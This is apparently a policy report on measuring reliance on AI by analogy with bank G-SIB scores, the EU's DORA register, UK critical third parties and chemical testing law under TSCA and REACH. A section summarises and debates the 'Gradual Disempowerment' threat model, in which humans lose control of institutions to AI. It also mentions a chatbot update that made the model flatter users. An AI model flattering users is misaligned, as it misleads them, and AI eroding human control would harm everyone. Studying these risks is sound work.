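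The United States partly avoids this problem by calculating two scores. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) explains that the second score multiplies most of a bank's amounts by fixed numbers instead of dividing them by a global total that changes every year. A bank that grows therefore gets a higher second score even if its rivals grow just as fast. The bank must meet the larger of the two resulting requirements. But the second score replaces substitutability with short-term borrowing, so it is no better at showing how hard a bank would be to replace.

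### Banks that shrink for New Year's Eve

Most indicators are measured on a single day, usually 31 December. The Committee publishes the totals and the cut-offs, so a bank can work out how much it would need to shrink by that date to lower its capital requirement.

At 233 points, Northbank is just inside the second bucket. Suppose it cuts its derivatives by about a fifth in late December, lowering its share from 3.0% to 2.4%. Its complexity score falls from 170 to 150 and its overall score falls to 229, which puts it in the lowest bucket. If it has €600 billion in risk-weighted assets, the cut frees €3 billion of capital. Northbank can then rebuild its derivatives in January.

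Regulators call this window-dressing, and there is good evidence that banks do it. *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024) uses data from 2010 to 2022 on 70 of the largest banks in 16 jurisdictions. Banks do less business at the end of December for many reasons, including holidays and other rules that use year-end figures. To isolate the effect of the G-SIB rule, the study compares banks close to a bucket's edge, which had most to gain from a small cut, with banks further away. The two groups behaved similarly before the rule took effect in 2016, but afterwards the banks near an edge cut their derivatives significantly more.

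The researchers attribute about half of the year-end fall in these contracts, around €30 trillion, to the rule. That is a "notional" amount, the sum used to calculate payments under the contracts, and the money at risk is far smaller. It is about 5% of the world total, although *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework* (2024), by the same three economists, gives a range of 3% to 5%. The effect is large for an indicator that makes up only 6.67% of the score. The researchers found a similar pattern in repos, a form of short-term borrowing against securities, though the evidence was weaker.

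*Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?*, an analysis by Pliszka and Schlam for Germany's central bank, found that banks on the G-SIB list cut their exposures at year-end about twice as strongly as other large international banks, then rebuilt them about twice as strongly in January. The practice probably changed how some banks were regulated. Naylor and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2014 and 2020, it lowered capital requirements for up to 13 EU banks and kept three off the list altogether.

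The largest US banks dispute that they window-dress their scores. *GSIB Scores and Window Dressing*, published by their trade group, the Financial Services Forum, argues that US data from 2018 to 2023 show no "clear, compelling, and incontrovertible" case of systematic window-dressing. Few economic studies could meet that standard, and the data begin after the rule took effect, so they cannot show how the banks behaved before it. The objection still has some force for US banks, because an average effect across 16 jurisdictions could come mostly from banks elsewhere.

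In March 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed replacing year-end amounts for some indicators with annual averages of daily or monthly values, so that a bank that shrank for one week would barely change its score. ISDA (2026), a trade association for the derivatives industry, and two other groups objected to daily values for derivatives. Banks periodically cancel contracts that offset each other, and the groups said daily values would include many contracts that were about to be cancelled. They asked for monthly values instead. Monthly values would take less work to collect but would be easier to manipulate, since a bank would have only twelve dates a year to prepare for.

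The Federal Reserve also wants narrower score bands for its second score, so that a small change in a bank's score has less effect on its extra capital. For example, if the extra capital rose by 0.1 percentage points for every 20 points of score, Northbank's cut from 233 to 229 would free €600 million instead of €3 billion. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reported on 1 December 2026 that the new rule was close to final. In October, the Basel Committee (2026) had published its final measures against window-dressing and a consultation on the scoring method.

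An AI company could keep its user count down by starting a promotion just after the count or moving customers to a reseller shortly before it, though it could not easily shed users for one day and regain them the next. Averages make these tactics less useful but are slow to reflect real growth, as ChatGPT's six-month average showed. Banks rarely double in size in a few months, so a yearly average suits them much better than it would suit a new AI product.

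Reporting is also costly, so regulators have to decide which companies should do it. Banks with exposures above €200 billion must now publish all 13 indicators, even though many are far from joining the list of global systemically important banks. Walker (2026) reports in *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting* that raising the threshold to €350 billion could exempt 24 banks. Regulators would then know less about banks that are growing towards the cut-off.

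### The EU's registers of technology contracts

Regulators score banks using figures from the banks themselves, but the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, collects information about technology providers from their customers. Banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies must keep a register of their contracts for information and communication technology, including cloud computing, software and data services. The register shows which contracts support a "critical or important" function, such as making payments or settling insurance claims.

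DORA tells supervisors to consider four things when they decide whether a technology provider is critical:

- how much a large-scale failure of the provider would disrupt financial services
- how important the firms that rely on it are
- whether they rely on it for critical or important functions, directly or through subcontractors
- how hard it would be to replace, including the difficulty of moving data elsewhere

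The European Supervisory Authorities, three EU bodies that cover banking, insurance and securities markets, make the decision. They begin with numerical tests from a separate Commission regulation. One test is whether a provider supports critical or important functions at 10% or more of the firms of a given type, such as insurers. Another is whether the firms it supports in this way hold 10% or more of the total assets of all firms of that type. The two tests can produce very different results. Suppose a country has 400 insurers and a provider runs the claims systems of the 12 largest. Those 12 are only 3% of the insurers, but they might hold 40% of the industry's assets.

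Providers that pass the numerical stage get a closer assessment. The supervisors then notify the providers they consider critical, and those providers can reply with a reasoned statement before the final decision, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU Regulators Announce List of Critical ICT Third-Party Providers* (2025).

Collecting registers of contracts from banks has a large advantage over asking a provider how many customers it has. A cloud company cannot make itself look smaller, because hundreds of banks report their contracts with it separately. If it claimed that only 50 banks used it for payments and the registers showed 200, supervisors would know which banks to ask about the discrepancy. The registers also record what each customer uses the service for, which a user count does not. A count of business users would treat a bank that runs its payments on a cloud service the same as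 a bank that uses the service for its staff newsletter.

Substitutability is still partly a matter of opinion. On the standard EU form, each firm rates how easily it could replace a provider, from easily to not at all. A firm has some reason to be optimistic, because admitting that it has no alternative invites questions from its supervisor. Firms also answer separately. Each of 100 banks might be right that it could move to another cloud company in three months, but if all 100 had to move at once, the other companies might not have enough capacity or engineers. Market share is a flawed measure, but it does reflect this problem.

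### Who is on the list

ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) announced the first list of these providers on 18 November 2025. It has 19 companies, according to HSF Kramer's *European Supervisory Authorities reveal first CTPPs under DORA*. They include the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and IBM, as well as Bloomberg, the London Stock Exchange Group and the telephone company Orange, according to National Technology's *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*. A bank has a serious problem if its branches lose their network connection, even though few people would think of Orange as an advanced technology risk. The supervisors still counted 19 designated providers in their annual report on 2025, according to Sikder (2026), in *EU Regulators Advance Third-Party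 ICT Oversight Under DORA and Reiterate Crypto Warnings*. They appear not to have published a new list by early December 2026.

The list includes no specialist AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM all make AI models, but they also sell cloud computing or business software to much of the financial industry, which is the more likely reason for their designation.

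Supervisors therefore reach specialist developers mainly through cloud companies. For example, a bank can use Anthropic's model Claude through Amazon's cloud and have a contract only with Amazon. European supervisors can examine how Amazon would keep its service running, but they have no direct oversight of Anthropic. If Anthropic retired the model, or released a new version that was worse at spotting fraud, the bank could have a serious problem even if Amazon's cloud kept running normally.

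Since DORA's criteria include reliance through subcontractors, the supervisors could in principle designate a developer that many banks rely on indirectly, but they would first need to know about that reliance. A bank that buys software for checking loan applications may not know which model the software uses, and the software company may change models without telling its customers.

The supervision mainly covers continuity and security. According to Morgan Lewis, supervisors can assess how a designated company manages risk, reports incidents, secures its systems and deals with subcontractors. This is a reasonable response to the danger that many institutions lose a service at once, but it would do much less about a model that stays available and gives biased or flattering answers.

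About 30 supervisors were due to begin this work in 2026, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. That is roughly one and a half per designated company, and these companies include some of the largest technology companies in the world. The supervisors do not have to check every contract, because financial firms remain fully responsible for managing their own dependence. Companies that are not designated can volunteer for supervision. A smaller cloud provider might do so to reassure banks, although it would take on the costs of being supervised.

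### The UK's four critical third parties

The UK applies similar ideas to fewer companies and with less calculation. Its regime for "critical third parties" came into force on 1 January 2025, but the Treasury made no designations for a year and a half (HSF Kramer, *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime*, 2026). The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026. They cover Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, according to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) in *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The FCA oversees these companies jointly with the Bank of England and its banking supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority.

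The regulators recommend companies and the Treasury decides. HM Treasury's *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024) expected this process to take about six months in each case. Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026) reports that more designations should follow on a rolling basis. The UK list also has no specialist AI developer yet.

A case-by-case decision is harder to game than a score because firms have no threshold to stay below, but it is also slower and less predictable. If an AI developer's models spread through British banks in six months, regulators would need time to write a recommendation, and the Treasury would need about another six months to act on it. That delay may be tolerable for cloud computing, because banks take years to move their systems, but they can add a chatbot to existing software in days.

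### Counting AI in finance

Financial regulators know that their lists do not yet measure reliance on AI. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) looked at how authorities could track it. The FSB surveyed and interviewed its members, which include central banks and finance ministries, and consulted others. Its advice is not binding.

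The FSB (2025) suggests using both direct indicators and proxies. Direct indicators, such as the share of banks that use a given model to approve loans, would measure AI use itself. A proxy might be how much banks spend on AI, which is easier to find out but is a poor guide to what would happen if the AI stopped working. For AI suppliers, the FSB focuses on how critical their services are, how easily customers could replace them, and how concentrated the market is.

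These are close to DORA's criteria, and the same product could score differently on each. Suppose that 80% of banks use one company's model to summarise meetings, and 15% use another's to decide which card payments to block. The first market is more concentrated. But if both models failed for a week, staff could take their own notes, whereas a bank without fraud checks would have to stop card payments or accept large losses. An indicator that counted only how many banks use each provider would wrongly rank the first company as more critical.

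In practice, authorities could supply few of these numbers. According to Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025), the FSB said monitoring was at an "early stage". It found dependence on outside providers especially hard to track because data were scarce and providers were not transparent. Central Banking's *FSB urges tighter oversight of AI adoption in finance* adds that definitions and reporting requirements differ between authorities. If one country counts every statistical fraud filter as AI and another counts only language models, the first may report that nearly all its banks use AI and the second that a third do, even if their banks are identical.

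The supply chain was also changing quickly. The FSB saw more competition in hardware and new companies with more flexible products, which should make providers easier to replace. It also saw global technology companies taking control of more parts of the chain, which makes providers harder to replace. If one company makes the chips, runs the cloud and trains the model, a bank's three contracts with it may share a single point of failure. According to slides by Oezcan (2025), who works in the FSB's secretariat, existing rules already address many of the vulnerabilities, but data gaps require more work.

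Finance is well suited to this kind of measurement because its supervisors are experienced and its firms are legally required to report and used to doing so. If financial regulators can't yet say how many banks depend on a particular model, health and education ministries probably can't learn the same about their own sectors from existing records.

### A register for hospitals

A contract register would still be the easiest part of financial regulation to copy. Each hospital would list the AI products it pays for, what it uses them for, which model each one runs on, and what staff would do if the product were unavailable. A health ministry or hospital inspectorate would combine the lists. A hypothetical region with six hospitals illustrates what the combined list could show.

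| Hospital | Beds | Supplier named in the contract | Model inside the product | Days needed to change model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | Records company 1 | X | 5 |
| B | 800 | Records company 1 | X | 5 |
| C | 700 | Records company 2 | X | 10 |
| D | 600 | Cloud company | X | 2 |
| E | 500 | Records company 3 | Y | 90 |
| F | 400 | Records company 3 | Y | 90 |

If the register recorded only suppliers, records company 1 would look the most important, because its hospital customers have 45% of the 4,000 beds. Adding the models shows that model X supports hospitals with 3,100 beds, or 77.5%. None of those hospitals has a contract with the developer of model X, and the developer may not know that the hospitals exist.

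Model X would also come first in a ranking by share, as in the Basel method. The last column changes the picture. One simple measure of the disruption if a model disappeared is

$$\text{Disruption} = \sum_{\text{hospitals}} \text{beds} \times \text{days needed to change model}$$

For model X this gives 17,200 bed-days, and for model Y it gives 81,000. Far fewer hospitals use model Y, but it would cause almost five times as much disruption because its customers have no quick alternative. The result depends heavily on estimates that hospitals would have to make themselves, and hospitals would probably underestimate how long switching takes when several of them do it at once. An inspectorate could check a few estimates by asking hospitals to do a practice switch.

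The measure also counts every bed equally, though a hospital where the AI drafts letters would suffer much less from losing it than one where it reads scans. The register could record the AI's task, but only a withdrawal test, like those in the colonoscopy studies, would show how much worse staff perform without the AI.

This information, unlike a user count for a new product, can exist before any patient is affected, because a hospital normally signs a contract before it starts using a model. If hospitals updated the register with each new contract instead of once a year, a ministry could see that a model was about to be used for more than, say, 30% of beds. It could then require the developer to give a year's notice before retiring the model. Extra capital, the main duty for banks, would be less useful here because it makes a company less likely to go bankrupt but does not help a hospital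 whose supplier has decided to drop a product.

### Schools, government offices and the cost

The institution that signs the contracts should keep the register, even when another institution uses the product. Many schools get their software through a local authority, and government offices often buy through a central purchasing agency. Such an agency already has most of the contracts on file and would mainly need to add what each product does and which model it contains.

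The choice has a large effect on cost. The following figures are guesses, and they assume that a day of staff time costs €350.

| Who fills in the register | Number | Days a year for each | Yearly cost of staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 1,000 | 4 | €1.4 million |
| Individual schools | 20,000 | 4 | €28 million |
| Local authorities, on behalf of those schools | 200 | 20 | €1.4 million |

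A central team of 15 to combine and check the hospital lists might add €1.35 million a year, at €90,000 per person. The hospital register would then cost €2.75 million a year, or €2,750 per hospital. The first year would cost more, because most hospitals would have to ask their suppliers which models they use. A law could shift much of that work to suppliers by requiring them to name the model in the contract and report any change.

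Even if a register were cheap to keep, it would be a poor guide to dependence in schools, where much AI use involves no contract. If most pupils write their essays with a free chatbot at home, the school's register would not show this, although an outage in the week before a deadline would affect most of them. A register would also miss a doctor who checks doses with AI on a personal phone or a civil servant who drafts letters with a private account. Banks have this problem too, but they can monitor their staff's computers more strictly than a school can monitor what pupils use at home. To measure such use, a ministry would need anonymous surveys or the providers' own data, though neither would identify the tasks that depend on AI as clearly as a contract does.

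## Chemical law: separate triggers for hazard and exposure

A register of contracts can show which hospitals depend on a model, but not whether the model harms anyone. American chemical law has a trigger for that situation. Since 1976, the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) has let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) require companies to test a chemical if they produce a lot of it and many people come into contact with it, even when there is no evidence that the chemical is dangerous.

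### Two grounds for requiring a test

Section 4 of TSCA lets EPA issue a testing rule on either of two grounds, which EPA's *TSCA Section 4 Test Rules* calls the hazard finding and the exposure finding. For the hazard finding, EPA must conclude that a chemical "may present an unreasonable risk" to health or the environment. For the exposure finding, it must conclude that companies make the chemical in substantial quantities, and that either substantial quantities enter the environment or human exposure is or may be "significant or substantial". The November 2023 draft of the EU AI Act similarly treated capabilities and reach as separate grounds.

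On either ground, EPA must also find that existing data are insufficient to predict the chemical's effects and that testing is necessary to fill the gap.

The hazard finding also requires some exposure, but very little. In 1988, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that EPA needs only a "more-than-theoretical basis" for concluding that people are exposed and that the chemical is toxic enough at that level to pose an unreasonable risk. *TSCA—Chemical Testing Issues* (Bergeson, Campbell and Hutton, 2005) explains that even rare or single exposures can be enough. A chemical suspected of being toxic could therefore qualify under the hazard trigger even if only thirty people in one factory handle it. An unstudied ingredient in household paint could qualify under the exposure trigger because so many people use the paint.

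If suspicion were the only ground for requiring tests, a chemical could go untested because nobody had looked at it closely. EPA's *Testing of Certain High Production Volume Chemicals* (2000) describes a search for public data on 2,863 chemicals that companies made or imported in large volumes. EPA found no basic hazard data for 43% of them and a full set of screening tests for only 7%.

The exposure finding leads only to testing. To restrict or ban a chemical, EPA has to show that the chemical presents or will present an unreasonable risk.

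### The cumene case

TSCA does not define "substantial", and EPA used the word for years without defining it either. This became a problem in the Fifth Circuit's *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1990), a case about cumene, which manufacturers use mainly to make phenol and acetone.

In 1985, EPA proposed tests of cumene on the grounds of both hazard and exposure. The industry then submitted test results that weakened the evidence that cumene causes mutations or cancer, and EPA dropped the hazard finding. Its final rule in 1988 relied on exposure alone. EPA estimated that cumene plants released about 3 million pounds a year into the air, that 700 to 800 workers were exposed, and that 13.5 million people lived near the plants.

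The Chemical Manufacturers Association, a trade group, and five companies argued in court that exposure should count as "substantial" only when it would be likely to cause harm if the chemical were highly toxic. The Fifth Circuit thought this had "surface plausibility" but rejected it, because the exposure ground in the Act does not mention risk or toxicity. The judges also saw no danger of pointless testing, since EPA can't require tests if existing data let it predict that the chemical will do no harm.

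The manufacturers won on a different point. In 1981, EPA had declined to set numbers until it had more experience, and nine years later it still had no public standard. Its lawyers told the court that "significant" refers to how much of a chemical people are exposed to, and "substantial" to how many people are exposed. The court would not uphold the rule on that basis, because EPA had not used this distinction when it wrote the rule. The rule even seemed to contradict the distinction. If only the number of people mattered, EPA had little reason to discuss 800 workers when millions of people lived nearby.

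In April 1990, the court sent the rule back and told EPA to state its criteria. The court left the testing requirement in force, partly because the first round of tests was probably complete by then.

### What "substantial" means in numbers

EPA published its criteria in May 1993. A chemical must meet the production threshold and at least one of the other criteria. The table applies the criteria to the figures EPA had used for cumene.

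| Quantity | Threshold | Cumene | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production and imports | 1 million pounds a year (about 454 tonnes) | 3.3 billion pounds | Yes |
| Release to the environment | 1 million pounds a year, or 10% of production if that is less | 3 million pounds | Yes |
| Workers exposed | 1,000 | 700–800 | No |
| Consumers exposed | 10,000 | No estimate | – |
| General population exposed | 100,000 | 13.5 million living near plants | Yes |

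The manufacturers had estimated releases at 844,000 pounds a year, below the release threshold. Cumene would still have qualified because of the people living near the plants, however little each of them breathed.

EPA decides case by case whether exposure is "significant", meaning that a smaller group has such direct contact with a chemical that testing is justified. It set no numerical threshold for this. Either widespread or intense exposure can therefore trigger the policy, whereas the EU's Digital Services Act uses only a count of users. A provision like EPA's could cover a companion chatbot with relatively few but very heavy users.

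The thresholds for people also rise tenfold from workers to consumers and tenfold again to the general population, presumably because workers tend to receive the largest doses. An AI rule could likewise set a lower threshold for people who use a chatbot as a therapist than for people who use it to look up recipes.

The production threshold is a sensible way to concentrate effort, because in EPA's figures chemicals above 1 million pounds were 11% of those on its inventory but 95% of total production by weight. Like Ofcom's threshold of 7 million users, it does not mark a point where harm begins. Production is also a poor guide to contact with the public, which is a good reason to require evidence of release or exposure as well. For example, manufacturers turn nearly all the cumene that stays in the country into other products.

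### Rough numbers are enough for a test

Two months after EPA set these criteria, its *Multi-Substance Rule for the Testing of Neurotoxicity* (1993) required tests of ten solvents, including acetone, for damage to the nervous system. EPA chose them by identifying 14 substances based on their exposure and release, then removing four that companies had already tested adequately.

The manufacturers complained that EPA had used "gross indicators", such as the number of workers and the total amount released. They wanted it to consider how long people were exposed, at what concentrations, and whether they wore protective equipment. EPA agreed that more detail would be desirable but thought it more appropriate when deciding whether to regulate a chemical than when deciding whether to test one. Measuring exposure in every type of workplace would have been expensive, and EPA would have had to do it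 before knowing whether the solvents were harmful. Heim and Koessler reason the same way about AI when they advise that cruder proxies should trigger lighter duties.

The exposure indicators could be very rough. EPA's *Testing of Certain High Production Volume Chemicals; Third Group of Chemicals* (2011), a rule on 15 chemicals, used some estimates of worker exposure from a survey that had ended in 1983. EPA judged from each chemical's reported uses whether at least 10,000 consumers might be exposed, without counting them. Bergeson and colleagues report that industry often argues such evidence is outdated and flawed. It would be weak support for a ban, but a mistaken testing rule costs only the price of the tests.

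EPA estimated that testing cumene would cost between $800,000 and $1.16 million, while manufacturers said it could cost up to $2.7 million. Even the manufacturers' figure is less than a tenth of a cent for each pound of cumene made in 1984. Similarly, a $10 million study would cost less than one cent for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, but $10 per user for a service with a million users.

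EPA also applies exposure criteria to chemicals that are not yet on the market. In its *Exposure-Based Policy under Section 5 of TSCA*, EPA considers testing for new chemicals with an estimated production of at least 100,000 kilograms a year if they also meet criteria for exposure or release. An AI regulator could similarly use forecasts for new products, although a company's guess at how many people will use a chatbot is probably less reliable than a factory's production plan.

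### Why EPA seldom used it

EPA has required few tests on either ground. Its testing rules covered about 120 chemicals by 2004, according to Bergeson and colleagues. They also list four large rules that EPA proposed between 1991 and 2000, only one of which was final by early 2005. By contrast, more than 1,200 high-volume chemicals (43%) had no public hazard data.

The exposure finding still required EPA to gather evidence for each chemical, invite comments and write a rule that could withstand a court challenge. In December 2000, EPA proposed tests for 37 high-volume chemicals on exposure grounds. The final rule, *Testing of Certain High Production Volume Chemicals*, covered 17 when it came out in 2006. Rules for two more groups of chemicals followed in 2011.

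EPA had proposed 29 chemicals for the last of these groups but dropped 12 because newer data showed that they no longer met the criteria for production, exposure or release. EPA did not explain why these figures had fallen. Some companies may have cut production to avoid the tests, but demand may also have changed, or the original data may have been out of date.

The threat of a rule may have achieved more than the rules themselves. EPA ran a voluntary programme at the same time, and by November 2000, 469 companies had offered to provide data on 2,155 chemicals, about three-quarters of the high-volume list. EPA planned to require tests of the chemicals in its proposed rule unless a company volunteered and then delivered the data. Some companies would probably have taken part anyway, and a promise of data is less useful than a finished study, but individual rules covered far fewer chemicals.

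Under the 2016 amendments to TSCA, EPA sorts chemicals into high and low priority and evaluates the risks of the high-priority ones, as Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA Issues Final TSCA Framework Rules* (2017) explains. If EPA needs data for this work, it can issue an order to a company without first making a hazard or exposure finding. The exposure finding is still in the Act, but EPA has to write a full rule to use it, while it can use the hazard finding by issuing an order. EPA therefore has less reason to rely on exposure alone than it did before the amendments.

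### REACH makes the duty automatic

Under the EU's main chemicals law, a 2006 regulation known as REACH, a company that makes or imports at least 1 tonne of a substance a year must normally register it before selling it, even if no regulator has made a finding about it. The registration must include data on the substance's hazards, and the requirements increase with tonnage.

| Tonnes a year, per company | Examples of what the company must provide |
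|---|---|
| 1 | Physical properties and basic toxicity tests, with lighter requirements for some older substances |
| 10 | Tests of repeated exposure over about a month, and an assessment of how to use the substance safely |
| 100 | A 90-day study and tests for effects on unborn young |
| 1,000 | Further tests for effects on reproduction and development |

A company can often replace a test with other evidence, such as results for a similar substance. Before it runs one of the longer animal studies, it must propose the test to the European Chemicals Agency, which runs the system.

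REACH has produced data on far more substances than EPA's testing rules, but many registrations have been poor. In 2018, the European Chemicals Agency found important information missing from roughly three-quarters of the registrations it examined closely. It chose many of them because it suspected gaps, so the proportion among all registrations was probably lower. The EU later raised the share that the agency must check from 5% to 20% in each tonnage band. An automatic duty to submit data saves the regulator from justifying every test in advance, but the regulator then has to read the submissions. The Commission's small AI evaluation unit would face the same problem if every popular model came with a long safety report.

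The bands also give companies a reason to keep sales below a threshold. Suppose a company sells 105 tonnes of a substance a year at a profit of €1,000 per tonne, and the tests for the 100-tonne band cost €400,000. If it cut sales to 99 tonnes, it would avoid the tests and lose €6,000 a year, so the lost profit would take about 67 years to equal the cost of the tests.

There is only indirect evidence that companies reduce their sales to stay below a tonne. In 2001, the European Commission estimated that about 30,000 existing substances were on the market in amounts above 1 tonne. By the final registration deadline for existing substances in 2018, companies had registered about 21,500. Some may have reduced their sales for this reason, but others dropped products they no longer thought worth selling, and the original estimate may have been too high.

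Because REACH counts each company separately, ten importers could each bring in 900 kilograms of the same substance without any of them having to register it, although the total would be 9 tonnes. EPA adds up production across all companies, so splitting it among several firms does not avoid the threshold. A user threshold applied separately to each AI service has the same weakness as REACH.

### Applying this to AI

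AI regulators could borrow from chemical law the duty to study a product's effects once it is widely used. Wide use is a much better reason to study a product than to ban it, since people may use it because it is good. A law could require a chatbot provider with 10 million users to pay for a study of whether people become worse at a task after relying on the chatbot, even if nobody had yet shown that they do.

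TSCA's requirement that existing data be insufficient before EPA can order tests would also be worth copying in AI regulation. EPA did not require tests of four solvents because adequate ones already existed. Under a similar rule, an AI company would not have to pay to study a question that independent researchers had already answered, and regulators could direct the money to questions nobody had studied.

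The comparison is weaker in other respects. A chemical company decides how many tonnes to make, so it can anticipate reaching a threshold and prepare the tests. An AI company has less control over how many people adopt its product, particularly if others build on its model. If it publishes the weights, it can't limit use at all. Otherwise, it could cap registrations during a study, but that would turn a duty to produce information into a temporary limit on sales.

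A chemical also stays the same after a company sells it. Acetone today is the same substance that companies tested in the 1990s, so a good test remains useful to every manufacturer for decades. EPA's *Sunset dates of chemicals subject to final TSCA section 4* lists the dates when the duties for each chemical expire. A chatbot can change in a day, so a study of ChatGPT in March 2025 would have revealed little about the April update that made it flatter users. Regulators would have to reserve long studies for effects that depend less on the exact version, such as loss of skill.

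The most serious difference is in what a test can establish. For the solvents, EPA required laboratories to expose rodents to the vapour for 90 days and examine their movement, nerves and performance on a memory and learning task. EPA called this a modest programme and acknowledged that 90 days was a substitute for longer exposure. Still, the laboratories could compare the exposed animals with others that had breathed clean air.

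Researchers can do something similar for some effects of AI by sending the same prompts to two versions of a chatbot, or by randomly assigning people to work with or without one. But loss of skill takes time to appear, and the colonoscopy studies produced conflicting results even after thousands of examinations.

For structural harm, there may be no unexposed group. If most large employers screened applications with the same model, researchers could compare regions that adopted it early and late, but applicants in both would read the same online advice about how to score well with it. TSCA lets EPA require testing only when it is necessary to develop the missing data, which assumes that a test could supply them. If an AI regulator ordered one company to measure a change across a whole society, the company would probably produce an expensive report that didn't answer the question. The regulator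 would do better to make the company release detailed figures on who uses the model and for what, so that outside researchers could follow the change over several years.

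## Risks that no single company's numbers show

Some harms could grow while every AI provider stays below its threshold and behaves well. Twelve chatbots with 35 million monthly users each could serve more than nine-tenths of the EU's population, if nobody used more than one. None would reach the 45 million users at which the Digital Services Act imposes its extra duties. A rule for this case would need a trigger measured across the whole economy. Under a rule of this kind in banking, regulators can raise every bank's capital requirement when lending in a country grows unusually fast.

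### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the most far-reaching argument that adoption itself could be dangerous. It argues that governments, markets and cultures serve people partly because people vote, protest and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people's work. A government that lives on taxes from skilled workers has a reason to pay for schools, and one that relies on human police and soldiers has to avoid orders they would refuse. Companies need customers, and most customers have money because they have jobs.

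If AI did most of the work that institutions now need people for, institutions would have less reason to look after people. States funded by oil revenue are a partial precedent, since they depend less on their citizens and often give them less say. Culture might change in a similar way. In the past, an idea that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them, but AI systems could keep spreading such an idea even if it harmed people.

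Attempts to repair one institution may put more strain on another. Suppose AI replaces most wages, and the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. Nobody goes hungry, but citizens now depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues think such changes could reinforce one another until people permanently lose control of their institutions, which might even end in extinction. This could happen without any AI system seeking power or any company breaking a rule, because each company replaces workers when its competitors do.

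*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, accepts much of this but doubts that all humans would lose power. If human labour lost its value, income would go to the owners of capital, who would still be human, and governments could tax anything that AI systems earned. The likely result would be extreme concentration of power among a few owners and officials. They could ask truthful AI advisers to warn them, provided that developers had solved "alignment", the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The notes rate the disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment as about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

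Ownership may protect people less than this suggests, because property rights depend on a state that enforces them. People who lose their savings today can usually still earn a wage, but they couldn't if nobody needed their labour. People can also keep formal control after losing real power. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King doesn't decide how to spend the money it collects. However, English kings lost much of their power through a civil war and a revolution, so they are a poor example of people losing control without noticing.

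In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the argument includes feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. People who lose their jobs or distrust AI can organise, strike and vote, and such conflict has often changed the course of a technology. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-equipped security forces to make protest less effective. This serious worry applies only once a state has those forces, and opposition could start much earlier.

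Institutions plausibly treat people better when they need their work, so they might treat people worse as AI replaces workers. The claim that everyone will permanently lose control is much more speculative. A regulator doesn't have to settle that question, because even the milder outcome would come from millions of separate decisions to replace workers and wouldn't show up in any provider's user count.

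### When a better tool gives a worse result

A smaller but more precise result shows how individually sensible decisions can produce a bad outcome overall. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same group of candidates, choosing in random order. Each firm can rely on its own recruiters, who judge independently, or on software that gives every firm using it the same ranking. The software is more accurate than the recruiters.

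Suppose one of three candidates, Ana, is far better than the other two. A firm's recruiters rank her first 50% of the time, second 30% and third 20%. The software ranks her first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. Neither the recruiters nor the software can tell the other two apart. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring Ana, averaged over the case where it chooses first and the case where it chooses second.

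| | Other firm uses its recruiters | Other firm uses the software |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiters | 41.25% | 38% |
| Firm uses the software | 47.5% | 40% |

Each firm does better with the software whatever the other firm does, so both buy it. Each then has a 40% chance of hiring Ana, compared with 41.25% when both used recruiters. The chance that either firm hires her falls from 82.5% to 80%.

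The loss arises when the first firm overlooks Ana. If the second firm has its own recruiters, they assess the candidates independently and prefer her to the other remaining candidate 65% of the time. If it uses the same software, it gets the same ranking, in which Ana is next only half the time.

The loss in this example is small, and it would disappear if the software were much more accurate. Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples include a loss of about 4% with two firms and one of less than 0.2% with three. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved that, in a more general version of the model, the firms' independent choices always achieve at least half the best possible total, provided that each source of advice is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than wrongly. They find this reassuring, but a guarantee of half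 still allows large losses, and it weakens if the advice is systematically biased.

The loss occurs because the firms' mistakes are correlated. Two vendors with half the market each would cause the same loss as a single vendor if their programs made the same mistakes.

Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, rather than the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

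Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tested hiring decisions by ten models from ten providers. They measured "systemic exclusion", where every model rejects the same applicant. This happened in 5.6% of cases with the models' base versions and 17.3% after post-training. Part of the increase probably benefits employers, because the post-trained models agreed more about whose skills fitted the job. But they were also 3.6% less likely than the base versions to choose older applicants. Systemic exclusion ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups.

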